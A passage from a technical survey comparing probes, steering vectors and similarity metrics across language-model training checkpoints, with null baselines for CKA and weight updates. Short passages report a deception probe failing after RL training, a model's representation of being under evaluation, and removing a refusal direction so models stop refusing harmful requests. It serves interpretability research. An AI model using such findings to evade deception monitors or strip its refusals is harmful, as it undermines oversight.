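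Retrained probes can also improve after post-training. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons on XSTest, a new probe trained on the successor had an AUC 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had on the base model. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues in which one model's representation of being under evaluation was present in the base checkpoint and became stronger during SFT. Without examining the base checkpoint, one might have concluded that SFT created the representation.

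The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to assess. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos applied base-model probes to checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, and their AUC changed by at most 0.002. The activations had hardly moved, with an average cosine of at least 0.9998 per prompt, which is consistent with the small weight changes described earlier. He left these models out of the main study because a nearly unchanged model can't test whether a probe still works after a model changes. Reinforcement learning may sometimes affect probes more. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) reports a FAR.AI experiment in which a deception probe's AUC on other material fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after ordinary RLVR on coding.

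### Transfer without a causal role

A frozen probe can transfer perfectly even if the model has changed how it uses the information. Laubrock's negated statements are a real case that resembles change B. In the upper layers of OLMo 2, truth probes at the last prompt position transferred between the base and final checkpoints without loss. True and false statements could be told apart along the same direction throughout, although SFT had corrected the model's own answers.

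The model may also never have used the direction that a probe finds. Tsatsos's probes predict whether a well-behaved model should refuse a request, and he did not measure whether these models did refuse. A probe could depend on a feature that accompanies harmful requests, while refusal depends on a different feature. Either feature could then change without the other, and the probe's AUC would reflect only the one the probe depends on. Testing whether a checkpoint uses the direction requires changing the activations along it and observing the output.

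## Applying steering vectors to a later checkpoint

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Unlike a frozen probe, it works only if later layers respond to it. If a vector computed from one checkpoint also steers the next, the later layers of the new checkpoint must still respond to that direction.

### Making and adding a vector

The usual method is a difference of means. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, pair N requests with the same requests plus an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. They then compute

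v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ) and u = v / ‖v‖,

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ are the residual stream vectors at the last prompt token, with and without the instruction. While the model runs on a new prompt, they replace the activation h at one layer with h + cu, at every position. For format instructions they set c = z̄ − h·u, where z̄ is the average component along u on prompts that contain the instruction. Each activation therefore gets only as much of a push as it needs to reach that average.

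Researchers can also train a vector by freezing the model's weights, starting the vector at zero and adjusting it to raise a score. To test whether a model depends on a direction, they remove that direction from the activation h by replacing h with h − (h·u)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction.

Suppose someone makes a steering vector for the toy network by contrasting inputs that give a high output with inputs that give a low one. In the original network, this vector is (1, 0), and adding s times it raises the output by s.

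| Version | Effect of the original's vector | Effect of a vector made afresh | Does the computation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A: swap coordinates and readout | 0 | s | Yes |
| Change B: read the other coordinate | 0 | s | No |
| Change C: enlarge the unread coordinate | s | s | Yes |

A frozen probe does not detect change B, but the steering test does, because steering along h1 no longer moves the output. The steering test also gives a false alarm for change A. A new vector made by contrasting high and low values of x1 would tell the two changes apart, because it moves the output in A but not in B.

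However, if x1 and x2 always agreed in the inputs used to make the vector, the difference of means would point along (1, 1) and would steer B as well as it steers the original model. A difference of means includes every feature that varies with the intended one, and a later checkpoint may be responding to any of them.

### Normalised transfer

The usual measure of transfer compares two vectors in the same recipient:

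transfer = (score with the donor's vector − score with no vector) / (score with the recipient's own vector − score with no vector).

A value of 1 means that the donor's vector works as well as the recipient's own.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector per layer, with all the weights frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors raised the average score on six benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9, almost as much as full fine-tuning (43.8). They then exchanged vectors between related models:

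| Model family | Donor | Recipient | No vectors | Donor's vectors | Own vectors | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | Base | 0.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | Base | 12.0 | 20.8 | 36.4 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
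| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | Base | 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.28 |

In every family, the base model's vectors transferred better to the instruction-tuned model than vice versa. Across all 14 donor–recipient pairs, including those with the mathematics versions of Qwen, transfer ranged from −0.34 to 0.94, with ten pairs between 0.28 and 0.74. The typical vector lost more than half of its effect, so Sinii and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions seems too strong.

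The ratio is unreliable when the recipient gains little from its own vectors. The lowest value, −0.34, comes from applying the mathematics model's vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Instruct model gains only 3 points from its own vectors, so this is a loss of about one point.

Prompt format can affect transfer more than training does. For the Llama figures in the table, both models used the same chat template. When the instruction-tuned model used a different template, the base model's vectors left its score at about 11.7, while its own vectors raised it to 26.1. Transfer fell from 0.74 to about zero, although neither model's weights had changed.

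### From a tuned model back to its base

Stolfo and colleagues tested transfer in the backward direction by applying format-instruction vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the base models. The base models then followed the requested format better. In the 2B model, these vectors worked better than the base model's own, whether or not the prompt also stated the instruction. The base model's later layers could evidently already respond to a direction that the tuned model represented more usefully.

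Later results don't show that a tuned model's vectors are generally better. In the study by Sinii and colleagues, the tuned model's vectors achieved only 28% to 38% of the gain from the base model's own vectors. The methods probably explain much of this difference. Sinii and colleagues trained each vector to work in its own model, so they compared transferred vectors with strong ones, whereas a difference of means may be far from the best vector available. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted and trained vectors in 18 models. For bullet points, extracted vectors scored 0.88 and trained ones 0.89. For writing in French or as a pirate, extracted vectors did no better than no steering, while trained ones had a clear effect. A transfer above 1 may therefore mean only that the recipient's own vector was poor, and a failed transfer may reflect the method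 used to make the vector.

One can also subtract one checkpoint's activations from the other's on the same prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and an SFT version, using multiple-choice prompts that hint at a wrong answer. Adding the average difference to the base model's activations at one early layer made it follow the hint 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model. A random direction did not have this effect. On prompts without hints, the steered base model answered only 40% correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT model, so the vector reproduced one behaviour but not the whole effect of SFT.

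### From a base model to its successors

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a steering vector from Llama 3.1 8B works in two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct model and the SFT stage of Tülu 3. They made a truthfulness vector from the difference between activations on true and false statements, and used it to flip the models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the base model's vector scored within 0.04 of each later model's own vector on all six datasets. Frozen truth probes transferred about equally well. However, the vector came from the last prompt token, just before the answer, so it may partly represent the upcoming answer "TRUE" rather than a judgment about the statement.

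Refusal gave a more complicated result. They added a refusal vector to make the models refuse harmless requests, and removed it to stop them refusing harmful ones:

| Donor | Recipient | Refusals of harmless requests after adding | Refusals of harmful requests after removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SFT | 1% | 99% |
| Base | SFT | 85% | 99% |
| SFT | SFT | 100% | 79% |
| None | Instruct | 0% | 98% |
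| Base | Instruct | 8% | 95% |
| SFT | Instruct | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100% | 1% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction has limited forward transferability, although adding it to the SFT model worked well, with a normalised transfer of 0.85. Removing it had no effect, so the SFT model can respond to the direction without depending on it to refuse. As with exchanged caches, a claim of persistence needs evidence of both sufficiency and necessity.

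A steering vector can also transfer well when the later checkpoint has gained a new mechanism. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model interrupts its reasoning with a word such as "Wait" and tries something else. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces and computed a vector for each from its activations on tokens shortly before a backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 and induced backtracking about equally well in the reasoning model, but neither induced it in the base model.

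The normalised transfer is therefore close to 1, even though the direction causes backtracking only in the later checkpoint. Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. The ratio does not measure this change because it compares the two vectors' effects only in the recipient, so researchers also need to test whether the vector works in the donor.

### The best probe is not the best steering vector

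Probe directions and steering directions can differ even in a single model. Suppose a concept shifts the average activation by 1 along each of two directions, and that within each class, activations along the two directions are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 9. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, 1/9) because it gives less weight to the noisier direction, while the difference of means is (1, 1). Steering with the probe's weights would hardly move activations along the noisier direction, even if later layers depend on it.

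Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. A large λ gives a direction close to Δμ, and a small one corrects more strongly for noise. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, measured by KL divergence.

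In three instruction-tuned models, the best direction for steering truthfulness or sentiment was closer to the difference of means (Δμ) than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89 when used as a probe. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of Δμ's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, but directions between the two steered better than either.

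They also transferred steering vectors and probes between the models. Because the models come from different families, these directions have to be translated. If M maps model A's activations to model B's, and N maps B's back to A's, a steering vector v from A becomes Mv in B and a probe w becomes Nᵀw. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUC above chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

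This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the 12 cases involve only three models and two concepts, and the target probes were close to the maximum AUC. On the d′ scale, which separates high scores better, probes did better in 9 of 12 cases. The translations also fitted the test texts poorly, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Successive checkpoints need no translation, so the percentages don't predict the effect of a training stage.

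The results show why steering and frozen probes provide different evidence about persistence. Steering is the more demanding test, because a frozen probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. However, a failed steering test is harder to interpret if the vector came from a probe's weights, so the difference of means is the safer choice. A good steering vector may also be a poor probe. Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking direction was present in many kinds of contexts and did not cleanly predict when the model would backtrack. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small base model had more tool-specific dictionary features than its tuned version, even though steering the base model was ineffective.

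### Random pushes, dose and scale

Some behaviours change under almost any disturbance. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though their vector had a much larger effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions where the models' wrong answers were inconsistent, this raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. Steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors on questions the models could have answered correctly, but random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so that effect was probably not specific to the vector.

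The usual control is a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector. This can be too lenient, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the directions a model uses. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched the control to the steering vector by its side effect on neutral text. Another option is to use real vectors for other behaviours, as Ward and colleagues did with vectors for deductive steps.

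A dose curve, which plots a vector's effect against its strength, helps distinguish a lost response from a change in the scale of the activations. If training made a layer's activations 50% longer, an unchanged vector would be a third smaller relative to them. A vector that works only above a certain strength, like the one for backtracking, could then appear to fail completely. The best strength also varies between models. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for using analogies worked best at a strength of 1 in Gemma 2 and collapsed beyond that, while its effect in Qwen2.5 was still growing at 2, so comparing the two models at a single strength would be misleading.

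Cosine similarity between two checkpoints' vectors can't replace these tests. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that components with 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared norm can push behaviour the opposite way when applied alone. Two vectors could differ in such a component and still have a cosine above 0.97. Vectors can also transfer without being aligned, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports for one of its datasets.

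### Effects through another route

Like a patched state, a vector may produce the right behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Sinii and colleagues found an example in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where a vector trained at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without any steering, gave about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. If a vector like this transferred to another checkpoint, the transfer might show only that both models do better after the same opening word. Ward and colleagues checked for a similar shortcut and found that their base-model vector did not directly make words such as "Wait" more likely.

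The later checkpoint may also recover an old behaviour through a new pathway. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) writes a steering change permanently into a model's weights and then fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the change, yet in some cases the original behaviour largely returned. The paper suggests that the behaviour returned through another pathway. If so, the original steering direction would no longer control it.

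## Null baselines for judging the size of a change

If two checkpoints have a CKA of 0.94, it is hard to say whether training changed a lot or a little. The number means something only next to a null baseline, the score that the same metric gives when nothing of interest has happened. There are two quite different questions to ask, and each needs its own baseline:

- Are the two checkpoints more alike than unrelated models? The baseline is a pair with nothing in common.
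- Do the two checkpoints differ more than an unimportant change would make them differ? The baseline is a pair that differs only trivially.

A checkpoint can be far closer to its predecessor than to any other model and still have changed much more than is usual in ordinary training.

### Shuffling the inputs

A permutation test can show whether two sets of activations are related at all. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a version that works with any similarity score that has a known maximum, such as CKA:

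1. Run both models on the same inputs and compute the score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that each input's vector in one model sits opposite a random input's vector in the other. Recompute the score, and repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, and take a high one as the critical value τ. With 200 shuffles and a 5% error rate, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
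4. Rescale the result so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

Shuffling the rows of one model's activations breaks their pairing with the other model's rows but leaves the values within each model unchanged. The shuffled scores are therefore what the metric gives for activations of this width and variance when the pairing carries no information. A raw score can be rescaled so that the critical value from the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. With a critical value of 0.955, a raw CKA of 0.97 becomes 0.33. If the rows come in groups, such as the tokens of one text, the shuffle has to keep each group together, for example by moving whole texts.

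The test corrects for two things that can raise a score without any real similarity: having wide activations and few inputs, and searching over many pairs of layers.

### How unrelated activations can score 0.95

The effect of width follows from the formula for CKA. Suppose X and Y are independent, and each has n rows and d columns of independent values with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n products that average zero, so its expected square is n, and

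‖XᵀY‖²_F ≈ nd².

XᵀX has chance entries of the same size, but its d diagonal entries are close to n, because every column matches itself:

‖XᵀX‖²_F ≈ nd² + n²d = nd(d + n).

The same holds for YᵀY, so

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(d + n)) = d / (d + n).

Two unrelated sets of activations with a width of 4,096 would have a CKA of about 0.95 on 200 prompts, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.17 on 20,000.

These figures are only illustrative, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all shuffles as √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1), where D_X and D_Y are the participation ratios of the two sets of activations. If both were 20, the chance level on 200 prompts would be only 0.10. Published scores also suggest that the chance level is often well below 0.95. *PRISM* used 200 prompts per kind of text and found a CKA of about 0.41 between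 one layer of Nemotron-H before midtraining and the same layer afterward, and two related checkpoints could hardly score that low if unrelated ones scored 0.95.

Using few prompts also inflates the score of related checkpoints, which can make a heavily changed checkpoint look preserved. If the CKA would be c with unlimited data, it is about (nc + d) / (n + d) in the isotropic example. A true score of 0.25 then appears as 0.97 on 200 prompts and as 0.38 on 20,000.

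Debiased CKA removes this inflation without shuffling. The excess comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. Every input has a large positive dot product with itself in both tables, so the diagonals agree whatever the pairing. Debiased CKA sets them to zero and replaces the plain sum of products with

H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣKᵢⱼ)(ΣLᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

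where K and L are the uncentred tables with empty diagonals, and kᵢ and lᵢ are their row totals. The score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It averages exactly zero over all shuffles, with a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))), or about 0.007 for 200 prompts. It can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* how misleading uncorrected CKA can be. They compared magnetic recordings of people's brain activity with the activations of networks that had processed the same images. Uncorrected CKA was as high when they shuffled the recordings as when they paired them correctly. Debiased CKA was about zero in both cases, so the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the images.

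### Searching over layers

Researchers who compare unrelated models don't know which layers correspond, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would lie more than three standard deviations above the average by chance. Real layers are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Gröger and colleagues correct for it with repeated shuffles. They apply the same shuffle to all layers each time, record the highest score, and calibrate the real maximum against these shuffled maximums.

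When they did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap, whose chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on overall geometry. Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about overall geometry. In one family of language models, calibrating the maximum across layers turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, because the chance level of the widest-ranging layers also grew with model size. At layers fixed in advance, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend.

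Comparing successive checkpoints avoids most of this problem, because layer 20 of one corresponds to layer 20 of the other. But picking out the layer that changed most is also a search. Among 32 equally changed layers with independent measurement noise, the lowest similarity score will typically be about two standard deviations below the average.

### Why successive checkpoints nearly always pass

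All 204 vision–language pairs passed the permutation test, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow, even though one model in each pair processed images and the other processed captions. Two checkpoints from the same lineage share starting weights and process identical prompts, so they will pass after almost any training that leaves the model working. Passing is therefore no evidence that a mechanism has persisted.

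Weight updates can be compared just as easily with random matrices. A random m × n matrix has a stable rank of about mn / (√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the width if the matrix is square. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that the update's stable rank averaged 9.7% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. The figure for the pretrained weights was 17.8%, so both they and the update are clearly not random.

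The difference between two unrelated models can have almost the same stable rank as a fine-tuning update. Altaf noticed that the public SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, so the two don't share even their initial weights. Their difference has a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the real SFT update and 33.6% for noise. Altaf found the likely predecessor, with a cosine of 0.995, among the published midtraining checkpoints. It is therefore worth checking once, directly on the weights, that the two checkpoints are related.

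### Candidates for an unimportant change

No amount of shuffling can show whether a stage changed a model more than an unimportant change would have. That takes a further comparison, and there are several candidates:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What varies | What a clearly larger change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | Both checkpoints | The test inputs | The score doesn't depend on a lucky choice of prompts |
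| Repeated run | Starting checkpoint, data and method | The random seed | The change is more than an accident of one run |
| Continued training on the old data | Starting checkpoint, optimiser and number of steps | Nothing new to learn | The new data or objective mattered |
| Random noise of equal norm | Size of the change in each matrix | Its direction | The direction mattered as well as the size |
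| Training on an irrelevant task | Starting checkpoint and amount of training | The content | This particular content mattered |

**Resampled prompts.** *PRISM* compared midtrained checkpoints with the same models after reinforcement learning. The lowest CKA in any layer was between 0.9993 and 0.9999, depending on the model and the kind of text, and its standard deviation over 20 random subsets of 100 prompts was at most 0.0001. The score is therefore precise, but this doesn't give a baseline for judging the size of the change. Identical checkpoints score exactly 1 on every set of prompts, so resampling would confirm even a trivial difference. It also can't reveal the inflation from having few prompts, because every subset has it. Resampling is more useful for circuits, since separately extracted circuits vary even when the model doesn't.

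**Repeated runs.** *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues for this baseline because comparing two training recipes after one run each assumes that repeating a recipe would give the same result. When the researchers repeated theirs with other seeds, benchmark scores varied about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test questions would explain. The argument applies equally to measurements of internals.

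A few studies report internal measures from repeated runs. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two datasets and measured how its hidden states for various social groups shifted. The standard deviation between runs was 0.003. This shows that the shift is reproducible, but not that the content of the data caused it, because the runs also shared the starting model and the amount of training. To support their finding that SFT changes the final layers most, Zhao and colleagues mention a check with different seeds and a significant t-test. But the SFT checkpoints came from the models' developers, so the new seeds presumably changed only the test prompts.

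*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares ways of training a model on a series of tasks, using only one seed. On mathematics prompts, the method with the lowest CKA (0.13) was not the one whose activations had moved furthest. This may be a real disagreement, since the two metrics measure different things, but without repeat runs we can't rule out that another seed would have changed either ranking. The method that moved the activations most, by 97% on a relative scale, also improved the model's predictions of mathematical text the most, so a large change does not necessarily mean damage.

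When a training stage is repeated from the same checkpoint, the cosine between the two runs' movements is easier to interpret than the distance between the runs compared with their distance from the start. Suppose each movement is the sum of a common effect of squared length c and an accidental effect of squared length e, with the common effect and the two accidental effects all at right angles. The cosine then equals c / (c + e), which is the common effect's share of the squared movement. Comparing distances can mislead because the squared distance from the start to each run is c + e, while the squared distance between the runs is 2e. If the common effect were zero, the runs would be further from each other than from the start.

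In *PRISM*, two midtraining mixes, one with science data and one without, changed the weights of Granite-3.3 by almost the same amount (17.5% and 17.7% of their norm), but the cosine between the two updates was only 0.52. The researchers conclude that the mix determines where the weights end up rather than how far they move. Two runs with the same mix would also have a cosine below 1, so a repeat run is needed to measure how much of the gap between 0.52 and 1 is due to the data.

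**Continued training on the old data.** The most direct control for an SFT or midtraining stage would be to train the earlier checkpoint for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, but on more of the text it had already learned from. Any change would then come from further training itself. Published comparisons of language-model stages don't seem to include this control, although model families with public data and checkpoints, such as Olmo 3, would allow it. Retraining a sparse dictionary on an unchanged model applies the same idea, but it measures the dictionary's instability rather than the model's.

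**Random noise of equal norm.** *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a simple recipe for noise of a chosen size:

W̃ = W + γ · ‖W‖_F · Z / ‖Z‖_F,

where Z is a matrix of random normal values. The paper uses values of γ from 0.009 to 0.025 to see how much pretrained models degrade. To match a training stage, one sets γ for each matrix to the relative size of its real update, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F.

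Altaf used a null baseline with Qwen3-0.6B to test a claim that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights.

| Change to the base model | Change in effective rank | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.5% |
| Random noise of equal norm | 0.50% | 4.1% and 4.8% (two draws) |
| Random directions with the real update's singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
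| Real post-training update | 0.13% | 64.5% |

The effective rank hardly moves even when the change wrecks the model, so a stable rank can't show that a change is superficial. The experiment also shows that noise is a poor stand-in for an unimportant change, because noise of the same size as the real update does far more harm to this skill. But the real update did more harm to the model's prediction of Wikipedia text, raising perplexity from 18.1 to 50.1, while the noise raised it to 33.1 (lower is better). Which change is more damaging therefore depends on the behaviour tested. Quantisation seems to be a gentler reference, since some frozen probes still worked after it.

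For very small updates, rounding error is a baseline. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the stored weights didn't change during DPO, and 52% didn't change during reinforcement learning. Altaf simulated the rounding errors and found that only 13% of the DPO update's singular values and 3% of the reinforcement learning update's were larger than any that rounding alone could produce.

**Training on an irrelevant task.** The same paper has the most thorough example of this control. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, using about the same number of tokens each time. The figures are stable ranks as a share of the maximum:

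| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Random matrix | 43.6% | 35.4% |

The instruction update looks highly organised compared with a random matrix but unremarkable compared with the other runs, so its organisation can't be taken as a mark of alignment training. The most concentrated update came from scrambled text, which contains little to learn beyond word frequencies. Altaf has no explanation for this result. Repeating the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs with another seed and data sample changed their figures by at most 0.14 percentage points, so the differences between the SmolLM2 runs are real.

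It isn't obvious whether "the same amount of training" should mean the same number of tokens or the same number of steps. Python files are long, so the code runs took far fewer steps than the instruction runs for the same number of tokens. Matching steps instead required about 2.5 times as much code and raised the stable rank for Qwen from 9.4% to 11.4%.

Altaf also trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run as a control, with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of unseen pairs and the control in 51%, so the control had learned no preference. The stable ranks of the two updates were nearly the same, at 5.3% and 5.5%. At least in this small model, with fairly weak preference learning, the shape of the update came almost entirely from training on those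 texts rather than from learning which answers were better.

### A scale with two anchors

The two kinds of baseline can be combined in one scale. Let s be the score between the checkpoints before and after a stage, r the score between two runs of the stage that differ only in their seed, and u the score between the checkpoint and an independently trained model. Then

position = (r − s) / (r − u).

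A position of 0 means that the stage changed the model as much as a new seed changes the outcome. A position of 1 means that the checkpoints are as different as unrelated models. Suppose two studies both report a CKA of 0.94:

| Invented study | Repeated run (r) | Unrelated model (u) | Stage (s) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

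In the first study, the stage moved the model more than halfway to the score expected of an unrelated model. In the second, the change is barely larger than the difference between two seeds, but the stage may still have had a consistent effect. If the score falls in proportion to squared distance, a position of 0 means that c = e, so half of the movement is common to both runs. The scale also misses any change that the metric ignores. For example, Change B in the toy network leaves the hidden state's CKA at 1, so no choice of anchors would reveal it.

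Published comparisons of training stages rarely, if ever, give both anchors for activations. Shenfeld and colleagues measured CKNNA against the base model on Wikipedia paragraphs and found 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Both figures use the same base model and unrelated text, so they support the claim that SFT changed the representations more in these runs. Whether 0.94 means that the representations were largely intact depends on the CKNNA between two reinforcement learning runs.

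The baseline distance between unrelated models is easiest to measure for small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides nine new pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, that differ from the original Pythia models only in their seeds. For a larger model, the only available comparison may be another developer's model, which also differs in its data and design. Ding and colleagues used the distance between BERT models trained from different seeds as their threshold. This is a very high threshold for successive checkpoints, since a training stage could change a model a great deal without making it as different from its predecessor as an unrelated model would be.

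Altaf's data do allow the calculation for weight updates. For each matrix, the paper compares the 16 strongest output directions of two updates, with an overlap of 1 for identical subspaces. Here random subspaces take the place of the unrelated model, and the figures are midpoints where the paper gives a range:

| Updates compared | Overlap | Same kind of data, new seed | Random subspaces | Position |
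|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, different kinds of data | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| SmolLM2, different kinds of data | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, real and half-swapped preferences | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An overlap of 0.27 is close to the 0.28 between two runs on real preferences, so its low value doesn't show that learning real preferences changed the update's direction. The kind of data matters much more, particularly in SmolLM2, where the overlap between updates from different data is three-quarters of the way from the repeated-run value to chance.

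## Studies that apply several metrics to the same checkpoints

Two studies of internal change may disagree because they use different metrics, but their models, training data and test prompts usually differ too. A few studies avoid this problem by applying several metrics to the same checkpoints. They mostly find that the metrics give different results.

### The layers that change and the layers that matter

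Researchers often locate the effect of fine-tuning by looking for the layers that changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether those layers also do most of the work. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation from English to French, with two datasets per task. They then measured four things in each layer:

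- the change in attention patterns, as the KL divergence between the old and new attention weights, averaged over heads, positions and texts
- how well the logit lens recovers the right answer (the logit lens applies the model's final output matrix directly to an intermediate state)
- CKA between the two checkpoints
- causal importance, as the total edge attribution score of the layer's edges among the top 400 in the fine-tuned model.

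CKA fell most in the last tenth of the network, to roughly 0.7–0.9, and the logit lens results also changed mainly in later layers. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the most important. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change correlates only weakly with causal relevance.

They support this with plots and a measure of concentration, but give no correlation coefficient. The measure is the entropy of the layers' shares of the total, scaled from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread evenly across layers). It was 0.40 to 0.74 for importance and consistently higher for attention change. Importance was therefore concentrated in fewer layers, but both could still peak in the same layers.

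A larger problem is that the importance scores come only from the fine-tuned model. They show which components that model uses, including any that the base model already used in the same way. If fine-tuning kept an old circuit and strengthened only its last step, the circuit's earlier layers would be important but unchanged. The mismatch between importance and change would then be evidence that the circuit persisted. Patching activations from one checkpoint into the other would better identify the layers responsible for the improvement.

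The logit lens is also a doubtful measure of what a layer represents. An early layer may contain the answer in a form that only later layers can convert into output scores, and the lens would miss it. Its readings can rise after fine-tuning just because existing information has moved towards the directions that the output matrix uses. CKA doesn't have this problem, but its score for a late layer includes changes from every earlier layer.

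Li and colleagues checked the attribution scores by patching. Replacing the values on the top 400 edges with those from a corrupted prompt lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The top edges did more damage in all twelve cases. The large drop from random edges is surprising, because 400 edges are at most a few per cent of the total even in GPT-2 small. Patching may itself disrupt the model, whichever edges are chosen.

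They also fine-tuned two of the models on one task while freezing the components that it shared with a second task. This raised performance on the second task by between 2% and 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the tasks interfere in the shared components. Freezing an equally large random set of components would show how much of the benefit comes from training fewer weights. The study covers only simple tasks, and three of its four models have about a billion weights or fewer.

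### Which measures predict forgetting

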